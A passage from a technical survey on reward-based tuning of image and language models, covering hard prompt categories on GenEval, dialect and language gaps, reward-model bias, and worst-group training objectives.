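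GenEval2, a later and harder test, also groups prompts by the number of elements they contain. A vision-language model answers a question about each element. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the answers' scores. The geometric mean comes closer to requiring that every element be right. If two answers score 1 and a third scores 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.22.

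*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports GenEval2 scores for the open model Flux before tuning. Flux scored 89.2 for objects, 67.2 for attributes, 53.9 for counts, 41.5 for positions and 19.0 for verbs. It scored 61.4 on prompts with three elements and 8.7 on prompts with seven or more.

Having more chances to fail can't fully explain the low scores on longer prompts. If the model got each element right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get everything right on 61% of three-element prompts, 32% of seven-element prompts and 20% of ten-element prompts. The longer prompts must also contain harder elements, or the model must handle each element worse when there are many. These scores predate any reward training, so the small share of longer prompts in the reward data can't explain them.

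### Logged human ratings in 2023

In an early study of logged rewards for images, *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated about 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and asked people to label each as a good or bad match for its prompt. The prompts combined 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six, and eight backgrounds. Some asked for several things at once, such as two green dogs in a city.

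The last two columns of the table show which model's images raters preferred after training, for objects that appeared in the rating data. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Prompt type | Images | Rated good | Good images | Preferred tuned model | Preferred untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 6,480 | 34.4% | 2,229 | 69.4% | 11.7% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 2,450 | 58.9% | 10.0% |
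| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 1,606 | 53.3% | 14.4% |
| Combination | 15,168 | 35.8% | 5,430 | – | – |

Counting prompts were hard but not rare. They had 86% more images than colour prompts but fewer good ones. Based on share of images times mean reward, they would therefore supply slightly less of the training signal than colour prompts.

Lee and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict the labels, instead of training on them directly. They also trained it to pick out an image's original prompt from altered versions, such as "a red dog" from "a green dog". This extra task made the reward model more accurate. For objects outside the rating data, it gave the higher score to the image people preferred in roughly 80% of pairs.

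The reward model then scored the labelled images and 16,000 unlabelled ones, and the researchers minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre-training}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is reward-weighted fine-tuning. The second is ordinary training on 625,000 images from a large web collection, which limits the damage to image quality much as a KL penalty would. Without the second term, the average predicted reward was the same, 0.79, but the images looked less like real photographs. On the standard measure of that difference, where lower is better, the fine-tuned model scored 21.0 without the second term and 16.8 with it. The untuned model scored 14.0.

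Counting improved most in the human comparisons. It had no advantage in training signal, but it had the most room to improve. The untuned model already drew most colours correctly, and in those cases the tuned model could hardly do better than a tie.

The researchers also generated 16 images per prompt with the untuned model and kept the four with the highest predicted rewards. On counting prompts with familiar objects, raters preferred the tuned model in 33% of comparisons and the selected images in 35%. If about a third of attempts succeed, 16 images contain five or six good ones, so on these prompts tuning mostly made the model do reliably what it could already do some of the time.

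The tuned model won by 53% to 27% on counting prompts with objects outside the rating data, such as wolves and tigers. It may have learned something about counting that carried over to new objects, but the reward model may also have selected worse images for them. Raters' averages varied widely in these comparisons.

Lee and colleagues expected training on fresh images to work better, and later researchers mostly trained that way. Their study still shows that a hard group can do well on logged data, but this group had more than 2,000 successes, compared with 10 for the hard group in the earlier example of a log.

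### Hard categories in fresh training

Many recent runs build on *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which adapts GRPO to image models. These models turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps that normally involve no further randomness. Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step, so that each step has a probability that training can raise or lower.

The next table shows the share of fresh images that passed GenEval's checks before and after each of four training runs. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model trained on human preferences between images. The other three runs used GenEval's checks as the reward. The Flow-GRPO figures come from *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), which applied a stricter pass rule to 200 prompts. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model reword many of the prompts during training. *dFlowGRPO* (2026)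 tested its model on 20 kinds of object that never appeared in the training prompts.

| Category | DRM | Flow-GRPO | PromptRL | dFlowGRPO, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.84 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.74 → 0.76 |
| Two objects | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.42 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.78 |
| Counting | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.90 | 0.74 → 0.95 | 0.66 → 0.82 |
| Colours | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.79 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
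| Position | 0.24 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.95 | 0.22 → 0.93 | 0.32 → 0.71 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.45 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.76 |

Position was the hardest category for all four untuned models, and it improved most in the three runs that used GenEval's checks. Its lower starting score doesn't fully explain the larger gain, because in the Flow-GRPO run the odds of success rose about 93-fold for position but only about fourfold for colours.

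Position prompts were also easier than the hardest maths problems. At a success rate of 17%, eight images include at least one success 77% of the time, so training usually has a success to reinforce.

Learning from one position prompt also helps a model with others. A model that has learned to put a dog to the left of a chair can do the same with a cup and a vase, and the dFlowGRPO results confirm that such skills carry over to new objects. This may explain why, in the Flow-GRPO analysis, the tuned model succeeded at least once on 30 of the 31 prompts, out of 200, that the untuned model had failed in all eight attempts. The untuned model was probably unlucky on some of the 31, but in the maths experiments, most problems with no successes before training stayed unsolved.

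### Which prompts to train on

Some researchers train more on hard categories. *SuperFlow* (2025) set the mixture of training prompts according to the untuned model's accuracy, with seven parts for position, five for counting and only one for some other categories. A large gain on position after such training doesn't show that an unadjusted mixture would produce as large a gain. Wang and colleagues reused Flow-GRPO's training prompts for PromptRL, so their result isn't an independent check on Flow-GRPO in this respect.

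The wording of the prompts matters too. Wang and colleagues used a language model to reword GenEval's test prompts without changing their meaning. The Flow-GRPO model's overall score fell from 0.92 to 0.81, while an untuned Stable Diffusion 3 model's rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, so almost half of the tuned model's advantage depended on the benchmark's usual phrasing.

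In PromptRL, the language model rewords the prompt for some of the eight images in each group and keeps the original wording for the rest. Wang and colleagues varied how many images kept the original wording, then tested on original prompts only. Position accuracy was 0.51 when no images kept the original wording, 0.37 when one did, and 0.93 when two did. They found that the reworded prompts soon produced better images, so a single image from the original prompt nearly always scored below the group average, and training had no good example of that wording to reinforce. Accuracy on single objects never fell below 0.98, so an average over all categories would have understated the drop in position accuracy.

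Starting with easier prompts can help as well. Borse and colleagues trained models to draw groups of two to seven people with different faces. (Their method, DISCO, is unrelated to the DISCO method for skewed mixtures of text prompts.) They trained Krea, a model specialised in a particular visual style, either on all group sizes from the start or mostly on groups of two to four at first. Starting with smaller groups raised the share of images with the right number of people from 79.2% to 83.5%, and a measure of how often all the faces differed from 82.6% to 89.7%.

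### How well the reward separates good images from bad ones

Zhang and colleagues started from the same model as the Flow-GRPO run, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but their preference reward raised position accuracy only to 0.37. People may prefer an attractive picture even if the dog is on the wrong side of the chair, so a preference reward may seldom penalise that mistake. The runs also used different training prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

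*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison, although its method doesn't use a reward. A vision-language model criticises each new image and writes a better prompt, and the image model learns to produce from the original prompt what it would have produced from the better one. The position score on GenEval rose from 6.9 to 8.8 out of 10 with a critic from the Qwen family and to 9.9 with the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna, the largest difference between the critics in any category. On the harder GenEval2, though, position improved by less than 0.2 points with either critic, so better feedback isn't always enough.

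Even a check that seems exact makes mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's detector had marked as wrong and judged that 190 matched their prompts. These errors matter more as a model improves. If a model draws the right image 95% of the time, and the detector rejects all of the wrong images and 5% of the correct ones, nearly half of the rejected images are correct. Training then makes those correct images less likely.

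A reward can also omit part of what the prompt asks for. When Borse and colleagues rewarded different faces without checking the number of people, the model drew five people when the prompt asked for seven, since fewer people are easier to tell apart. Adding a reward for the right number fixed this. Their full reward, which also included a general score for quality and match to the prompt, raised Flux's GenEval2 score for verbs from 19.0 to 27.2 and for counts from 53.9 to 58.7, but the score for prompts with seven or more elements rose only from 8.7 to 11.0.

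*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes group-relative methods as scoring each image against others for the same prompt. As with text, the model therefore learns nothing from a prompt whose images all earn the same reward. Almost equal rewards cause a different problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four images earn 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the first gets a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same scores they would get from rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of 0.01 may be just noise in a learned reward, but it affects the update as much as the difference between success and failure. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on a log keeps such differences small, so the model imitates all four images about equally.

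Better image models may run into this problem more often. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the images for the same prompt were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For their example prompts, the similarity was 0.58 to 0.72 with the older Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 with Flux. Rewording the prompts lowered Flux's similarity to about 0.85, which is one reason PromptRL rewords prompts during training.

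*SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) spends less computing time on prompts whose images produce small gradients. It trains a small model to predict gradient size from a prompt's text alone, then selects prompts with large predicted gradients more often, though every prompt keeps some chance of selection. With Stable Diffusion v1.5 and fresh images, this reached the final GenEval score of random selection in about 44% as many training iterations. The method helps only with prompts whose images already differ in reward, so a prompt that always fails would come up less often.

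### Average reward and the hardest prompts

*iADD* deals with prompts that always or nearly always fail by changing how the model generates its training images. It stops generating unpromising images partway through and branches promising ones into several versions, so a hard prompt is more likely to produce a high-reward image for the model to learn from. The test prompts included a whale riding a bike, and the reward measured how well an image matched the text.

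They counted an image as a success if its reward was above 0.34, the 75th percentile of the untuned model's rewards. That percentile sets the standard for success and doesn't determine which prompts count as hard. (The hard prompts are the ones that the paper calls "rare".) For prompts about animals and their activities, the results were:

| Method | Average reward | Success on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
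| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 61.7% |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 56.7% |
| iADD | 0.383 | 78.3% |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 88.3% |

iADD did far better on the hard prompts than DanceGRPO and BranchGRPO, two other methods that train on fresh images, but its average reward was slightly lower. However, the success rates could come from only five prompts, since they are all multiples of 1/120 and each prompt had 24 images.

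In a separate test, the model had to draw railway tracks and tunnels whose lines converge correctly. On the hard prompts, iADD succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 21% for DDPO, an older policy gradient method.

Gains on hard prompts can come with losses on easy ones. Wu, Xing and colleagues grouped their test prompts by the untuned model's score. After tuning, scores rose on the low-scoring prompts and fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on the others. The researchers point out that their method learns only from images that the critic rejects, and that the low-scoring prompts had more room to improve. Chance probably also contributed, because prompts with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average when retested, even if the model hasn't changed.

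### Requests from ordinary users

Users of an image generator don't write prompts from templates. One may ask for a village fair poster with a cheerful scene in an old-fashioned style, and no object detector can check whether the result is right. The skills needed for that poster may also overlap little with those needed for other users' requests, so a hard group of prompts in a user log may benefit less from transfer than GenEval's position prompts do.

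Lee and colleagues chose to test counting, so counting prompts produced 24% of their images. In a log of requests, nobody would have set that share in advance. If only 1% of the requests in a log of the same size specified a number, and the model got a third of them right, the log would contain about 95 good examples instead of more than 2,000.

Users' clicks resemble DRM's preference reward more than GenEval's checks. Someone who asked for four dogs may still click on an attractive picture of three, and training on that click would then reward the mistake. Training on preferences can still improve counting, as DRM did by 30 points, but DRM's small gain on position suggests that such training doesn't improve every skill equally.

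## Languages, dialects and user groups

A company can also sort its prompts by who wrote them. Someone who writes in Bengali or Nigerian English may want the same things as other users and still get worse answers. Researchers look for such gaps by testing a model before and after tuning, or by testing the reward model that scores its outputs.

### Before and after tuning

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral at up to three stages: after pretraining, after supervised training on fixed answers, and after preference tuning, which trains on judgements of which answer is better. In one test, the model read the transcript of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

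The base models guessed only about 5% (Llama) or 8% (Mistral) of the words, regardless of dialect. One round of supervised training raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17. Subsequent preference tuning changed little.

Every group gained, and supervised training may have exposed a difference that already existed in the base model's knowledge. A base model that doesn't understand the task fails in every dialect, which would hide such a difference. Similarly, random guessing gave every group the same starting reward in Guo and colleagues' logs. The transcripts also came from different games, which may not have been equally hard.

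Ryan and colleagues then tested nine languages. The supervised data for one model, Tülu 2, were meant to be English, but 13% of the records were in other languages. The model's accuracy rose in all nine languages on a multiple-choice reading test and in six of the nine on a test of finding answers in a passage. On the second test, accuracy in Bengali fell by 8.2%. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of Bengali data, which made up 71 of about 1.3 million records. But accuracy in Bengali rose on the reading test with the same data, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

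*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between languages more directly, with fresh outputs. The team trained nine models on puzzles that a program can generate and check in many languages. They trained each model in separate runs for each of 11 languages, and in one run that mixed all 11 equally. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from runs that also rewarded reasoning in English.

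| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| Spanish | 27.5 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Korean | – | 23.5 | 26.6 |

Training on English prompts alone improved Swahili more than half as much as training on Swahili prompts did. Korean gained 26.6 points from the mixed run, which contained no Korean. A group with no records can therefore improve a great deal if it needs the same skills as groups that have records.

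Having a small share of the prompts reduced the gains more for some languages than for others. In the mixed run, each language had an eleventh of the prompts. English kept 92% of the gain it got from training on English alone, but Swahili kept only 64% of its equivalent gain. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination once, but these percentages are averages over nine models, so they are less likely to be flukes than a single result would be.

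Transfer can also be harmful. Three Qwen3 models that had already been trained to reason lost 12 to 16 points on hard maths problems in the training language and 14 to 21 points in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly prevented these losses. A KL penalty might have limited the damage, but Dobler and colleagues did not use one.

### Replies in the user's own dialect

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied 10 families of open models whose developers had released every training stage. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English, rewrote them in several other varieties, and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. On their scale, 0 means the replies don't differ at all, and 1 means they differ as much as the requests do.

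One seven-billion-parameter model's score for British spelling fell from 0.171 to 0.058 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on logged pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for African American English started lower, at 0.022, and fell to nearly zero. When asked to write in the dialect, the tuned model still used African American English features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default.

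Kou and colleagues also examined whether DPO had made replies that matched each user's variety more likely relative to standard replies. When they adjusted for how likely the replies were before DPO, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all 10 families. However, they chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the analysis they had planned showed a clear effect in only two families.

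Fewer than 1% of the prompts in two of the preference datasets contained recognisable dialect, so the researchers reran DPO on a small model with extra pairs that preferred a dialect reply. Adding 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the total, had no measurable effect on dialect features outside those pairs. Adding 60,000, or 33%, made the model match users' dialect more often in all four runs, but it also began to use dialect with people who wrote standard English. A different set of pairs, which also penalised unwanted dialect, increased matching without a detectable rise in unwanted dialect.

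### Reward models that score groups differently

A reward model could be the source of a gap between groups. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, call a reward model $M$ fair if its average scores for any two groups $G$ and $G'$ are nearly equal:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_G}[M(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X_{G'}}[M(x)]\,\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $X_G$ is the group's set of prompts and their answers. The groups can ask about different things, but the definition assumes that the true quality of the answers is the same across groups.

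Song and colleagues had no user prompts with demographic labels, so they used eight academic disciplines as groups, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper's title, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. They scored 2,000 papers per discipline with eight reward models. In every model, average scores differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines.

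Song and colleagues measure the gap as the largest difference between two disciplines' average scores, divided by the model's overall average. It ranges from 9.78% to 262.89% and is smallest for the two models that ranked highest on a standard leaderboard. They conclude that better reward models are fairer. But a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so its overall average is arbitrary. If two disciplines average 1 and 2, and the overall average is 1.5, the gap is 67%. Adding 10 to every score reduces the gap to 9% without changing any comparison.

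The share of score variation explained by discipline doesn't have this problem. It can be calculated from the test statistics that Song and colleagues publish, and it ranges from 3% to 18% across the eight models. For the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B, it is 16%, the second highest.

The assumption of equal quality is also doubtful. Experts wrote all the abstracts, so they are competent, but not necessarily equally good answers to the prompt. A mathematician's abstract may be two sentences long, and some titles reveal more of a paper's content than others. If quality differs between groups, an accurate reward model fails the test, while one that underrates the better group can pass.

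Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, largely avoid this difficulty by scoring professional translations of the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The four reward models they tested tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81), and English had the lowest average, although one might expect low scores for languages that a reward model knows badly.

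With one cut-off for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Yet the reward models usually picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time. *mR3*, a 2025 paper on training multilingual reward models, notes that existing ones still perform worse outside English. *mR3* and Zhou, Resck and colleagues can both be right, because a model can give high scores to answers in a language and still rank them less accurately.

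### How a biased score reaches the tuned model

If a reward model adds a constant $b_g$ to every score for prompts from group $g$, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective does not change, because the factor $\exp(b_g/\beta)$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. GRPO also removes the constant when it subtracts the mean reward for the prompt.

In reward-weighted fine-tuning on a log, a constant added to one group's rewards does not cancel out. If the constant is positive, the group gets more weight, but some of that weight goes to imitating bad outputs, as in the earlier log with groups A and B. Filtering a log with a single cut-off causes a similar problem, because it keeps more bad answers in languages that the reward model overrates.

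Errors in ranking don't cancel under any of these methods. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same prompts and answers in mainstream American English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. The models were four points less accurate on average at picking the answer that people preferred when the text was translated, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 gave higher average scores to replies in mainstream American English.

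Awkward translations may explain part of this. On pairs of human-written texts, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they aren't a close substitute for chatbot replies either.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) show how badly a reward model can rank answers for a minority of users. They trained one on comparisons from users with five preference styles. One style belonged to 60% of users, another to 25%, and the other three to 5% each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model chose the user's preferred answer.

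| Reward model | Minority users | Majority users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| With information about the user | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with more weight on minority users | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| The same, then trained only on minority users | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The ordinary reward model ranks answers correctly for minority users only 31.5% of the time, which means it usually gives the higher score to the answer they reject. The optimal policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $\exp((r_1-r_2)/\beta)$, so tuning on these scores would tend to make the policy less likely to give the answers those users prefer.

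PAFO trains a reward model on data from all users, then continues training copies of it on data from the minority groups. For each comparison, a single final model learns to match the score difference given by the version specialised for that user's group, and it doesn't need group labels after training. But most of the improvement comes from giving the model information about the user, which suggests that disagreement between users was a bigger problem than the minority's small share of the data. Zhao and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't tune a policy with them.

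A biased reward model may also leave the policy unchanged. The reward model for Starling, another chat model that Ryan and colleagues studied, rated the United States more favourably than 99.4% of other countries. Starling was trained on fresh outputs with this reward, but it still ranked countries much as its untuned version did. Ryan and colleagues think that the training prompts seldom raised the subject and that the biased scores therefore had almost no influence.

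### Constraining the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, try to remove the bias while the reward model trains on logged comparisons. In one version of their method, FARO, the average probability that the model gives to people's preferred answers must be nearly equal across demographic groups. A penalty grows while the groups are too far apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest remaining gap, beyond the tolerance that the developers allow, is at most

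$$\rho+c_1\,R\,T^{-1/2}+c_2\,\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n_{\min}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the error left by each round of training, $T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ is the largest penalty allowed, and $n_{\min}$ is the number of records from the smallest group. The theorem doesn't specify the factors $c_1$ and $c_2$. More computation can shrink the first two terms, but shrinking the third requires more records, so the guarantee is weakest when a group is rare. If $c_2=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the third term is 0.17 when the smallest group has 100 records and 0.017 when it has 10,000.

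A second bound limits how unfair the policy can become:

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between groups. The reward doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound would be the same for a biased reward model. The bound is also loose. In the three-draft example at the start, tuning moved the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.30, so the bound would allow the gap to grow by 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1.

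Choi and colleagues also state a theorem that a policy tuned with the constrained reward is at least as fair as one tuned with an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. The proof relies on the claim that a smaller gap in the reward can't produce a larger gap in the policy. This claim can fail if fairness means giving good answers equally often to every group. Suppose each prompt has one good and one bad answer, and the reference model gives the good one 50% of the time to group A and 10% of the time to group B. Let $\beta=1$. If an ordinary reward model scores the good answer higher than the bad one by 1 for A and by 3 for B, the tuned policy gives good answers 73% of the time to A and 69% to B. If a constrained model uses a difference of 2 for both groups, the figures are 88% and 45%. Equalizing the reward difference widens the policy's gap from 4 to 43 points because B's prompts were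 harder to begin with.

Choi and colleagues tested FARO with three small language models on multiple-choice questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. When a question didn't give enough information to choose a person, the best version of FARO lowered the bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma, from 11.9 to 9.0 for Phi-3 and from 11.4 to 8.0 for Qwen. Accuracy changed little for Gemma and Qwen and rose for Phi-3. The reward model itself selected the answers. The researchers compared it with the original language model, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

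### Test scores and harm to users

These studies measure test accuracy, reward-model rankings and the dialect of replies, so any harm to users is an inference. In one of Mire and colleagues' examples, a reward model gave the higher score to a refusal when a request for a partner's phone PIN was in mainstream English, but to an answer that revealed the PIN when the request was in African American English. A chatbot tuned on such scores might protect some users less well, but the researchers didn't tune one.

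A reply in standard English isn't necessarily harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English gave lower trustworthiness ratings to a chatbot that used the dialect than to one that used standard English. Kou and colleagues say that speakers of a variety should decide whether models reply in it.

None of the audits tracks whether people get worse advice or leave the service, as users do in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. The pharmacy records at least showed whether people collected their medicine after a reminder.

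### Few records, weak pretraining or faulty scores

A low score for Bengali after tuning could mean that the tuning data had too little Bengali, that the base model had never learned it well, or that the reward favoured the wrong Bengali answers. These causes often occur together, because a language with little text online tends to be scarce at every stage of training. Reward models can also be affected, since they usually start from pretrained language models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that reward models score inconsistently across languages, and suggests that the mix of languages in pretraining is responsible.

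An audit of the finished model can't separate the causes, but experiments that change one stage of training can help. *Aligning to What?* (2025) varied the base model, the preference data and the length of training, and added synthetic African American English in two versions. Almost every version still strongly associated dialect with job status when the texts differed in content, so a shortage of dialect data is unlikely to be the only cause of that bias.

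*DiaLLM* (2026) reports that further pretraining and supervised training largely determined dialect benchmark scores, and that later preference or reward training changed them only slightly. GRPO produced the most dialect features, but in direct comparisons on one model, the GRPO version's text was judged the least dialectal. More data would not fix a reward that counts dialect features without capturing how people write.

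To investigate the Welsh letters, the writing assistant's developers could ask Welsh speakers to rate several new drafts from the untuned model for each prompt. If almost all the drafts are bad, the base model is weak, and logging more of them would mostly add failures. If there are good drafts but the reward ranks them below bad ones, the problem is in the scores. If the scores match the speakers' ratings, the developers could add Welsh records in stages and see whether the letters improve. They would also need to check the thumbs-up clicks, since a user pleased to get any Welsh may approve a letter full of mistakes.

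## Training for the worst-off group

To test whether averaging the reward causes a gap between prompt groups, developers can change the objective while keeping the data and the model the same. If the worst-off group catches up, averaging was part of the cause. If it doesn't, the more likely causes are too few good examples, a weak starting model or faulty rewards. The test rarely isolates the effect of averaging completely, because a new objective can also change how fast the model learns.

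### Maximising the lowest group reward

Worst-group training replaces the average reward with the lowest group reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;J_g(\pi).$$

The objective no longer weights groups by their share of the records, so a group with 1% of the records determines it whenever that group's reward is the lowest. With losses instead of rewards, training minimises the highest group loss. As Liu, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), risk-averse fine-tuning usually guards against the worst outputs to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it doesn't protect a group of prompts that the model handles badly.

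The writing assistant from the earlier example must treat all prompts alike. Style A gets a reward of 1.0 on 90% of prompts and 0.2 on the other 10%, while style B gets 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. If the assistant uses A with probability $a$, the expected reward is $0.6+0.4a$ for the common group and $0.9-0.7a$ for the rare group. The worse-off group's expected reward is highest when the two groups' rewards are equal, at $a=3/11$.

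| Objective | Use of style A | Common group | Rare group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Lowest group reward | 27% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Largest shortfall | 36% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Changing the objective closes the gap completely here. The rare group gains 0.51 in reward, but the common group, which has nine times as many prompts, loses 0.29. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the company owes each group of users. The last row shows the result of minimising the largest shortfall from the reward each group could get alone, which is 1.0 for the common group and 0.9 for the rare one.

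If the assistant could tell the groups apart, it would give each group its preferred style under any of these objectives. Worst-group training therefore matters most when improving responses for one group makes them worse for another, or when ordinary training stops before the assistant has learned to respond well to every group.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The lowest group reward equals the lowest weighted average that any set of weights can produce:

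$$\min_g J_g(\pi)=\min_q\sum_g q_g\,J_g(\pi),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

The minimum on the right puts all the weight on the worst-off group. The algorithm approaches it gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Update the policy to raise the weighted average reward.
3. Measure each group's loss $\ell_g$, for example 1 minus its reward.
4. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$, where $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights change.
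5. Divide the weights by their sum and return to step 2.

In the example with two styles, let $\eta=1$ and suppose the policy always uses the better style for the current weights. B is better when the rare group has more than 36% of the weight. The rare group starts at 50%, so the policy starts with B, and the losses are 0.4 for the common group and 0.1 for the rare one. The rare group's weight falls to 43% after one round and 35% after two, so the policy switches to A. The rare group's loss is now 0.8, which raises its weight to 55%, and the policy switches back to B.

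Each round with B lowers the log of the ratio of the rare group's weight to the common group's by 0.3, and each round with A raises it by 0.8. These changes balance when the policy uses A in $0.3/1.1$, or 27%, of the rounds. The solution is therefore the average of the policies from many rounds, and the policy from any single round may serve one group badly.

The theory has the same limitation. For convex losses, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues prove that averaging the policy's parameters over $T$ rounds gives a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best possible. Their assumptions hold for tuning only a language model's last layer, not the whole network.

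DISCO's domain weights depend on how rare a group is, and MaxRL's weights depend on how hard each prompt is. Multiplicative weights depend on a group's loss, whatever its cause. Guo and colleagues' limit on the reward gap also responds to the groups' results, but it stops affecting training once the gap is small enough.

### Worst-group training on logged preferences

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh, Hu and colleagues published in 2024, applies this algorithm to logged pairs of answers. Let $m(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which tuning has changed an answer's probability. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss for group $g$ is

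$$\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{m(y^-)}{m(y^+)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss on one group's records. It falls when tuning raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The method minimises the highest group loss.

The algorithm draws one record at a time, so large groups come up more often. To correct for this, it multiplies the record's loss and gradient by $N/N_g$, the total number of records divided by the number in that record's group. A group with a tenth of the records comes up a tenth of the time, but each draw counts ten times as much, so on average the group's size has no effect.

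Ramesh, Hu and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to separate rarity from difficulty. They trained a simple policy on 300 comparisons from two groups, 20 times in each setting, and compared the adaptive weights with fixed weights that corrected only for group size. When the groups differed only in size, the fixed weights came close to the adaptive ones. When the groups were equally large but preferred different answers, the fixed weights had no effect because there was no size difference to correct, but the adaptive weights still reduced the highest group loss.

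They then tuned Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most popular one in the country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the version of their method based on IPO, which uses a squared loss, had a lower highest group loss and a higher lowest group accuracy than ordinary IPO.

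The weights rose for the second and fifth groups, on which the model had already done worst before preference tuning. If the numbering follows the order of the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most records, 712. If so, a small share of the data can't explain why both groups lagged. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues report no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

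### Reasoning tasks with fresh outputs

Training on fresh outputs needs a different measure of how badly a group is doing. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) that the GRPO loss can be zero whether the answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, so they update the task weights using rewards.

Strict worst-task training still failed in their test on three kinds of puzzle. Almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst at the time, and one of the others, an arithmetic game called Countdown, received almost none after the first steps. Their method, MT-GRPO, sets the weights from

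$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k,$$

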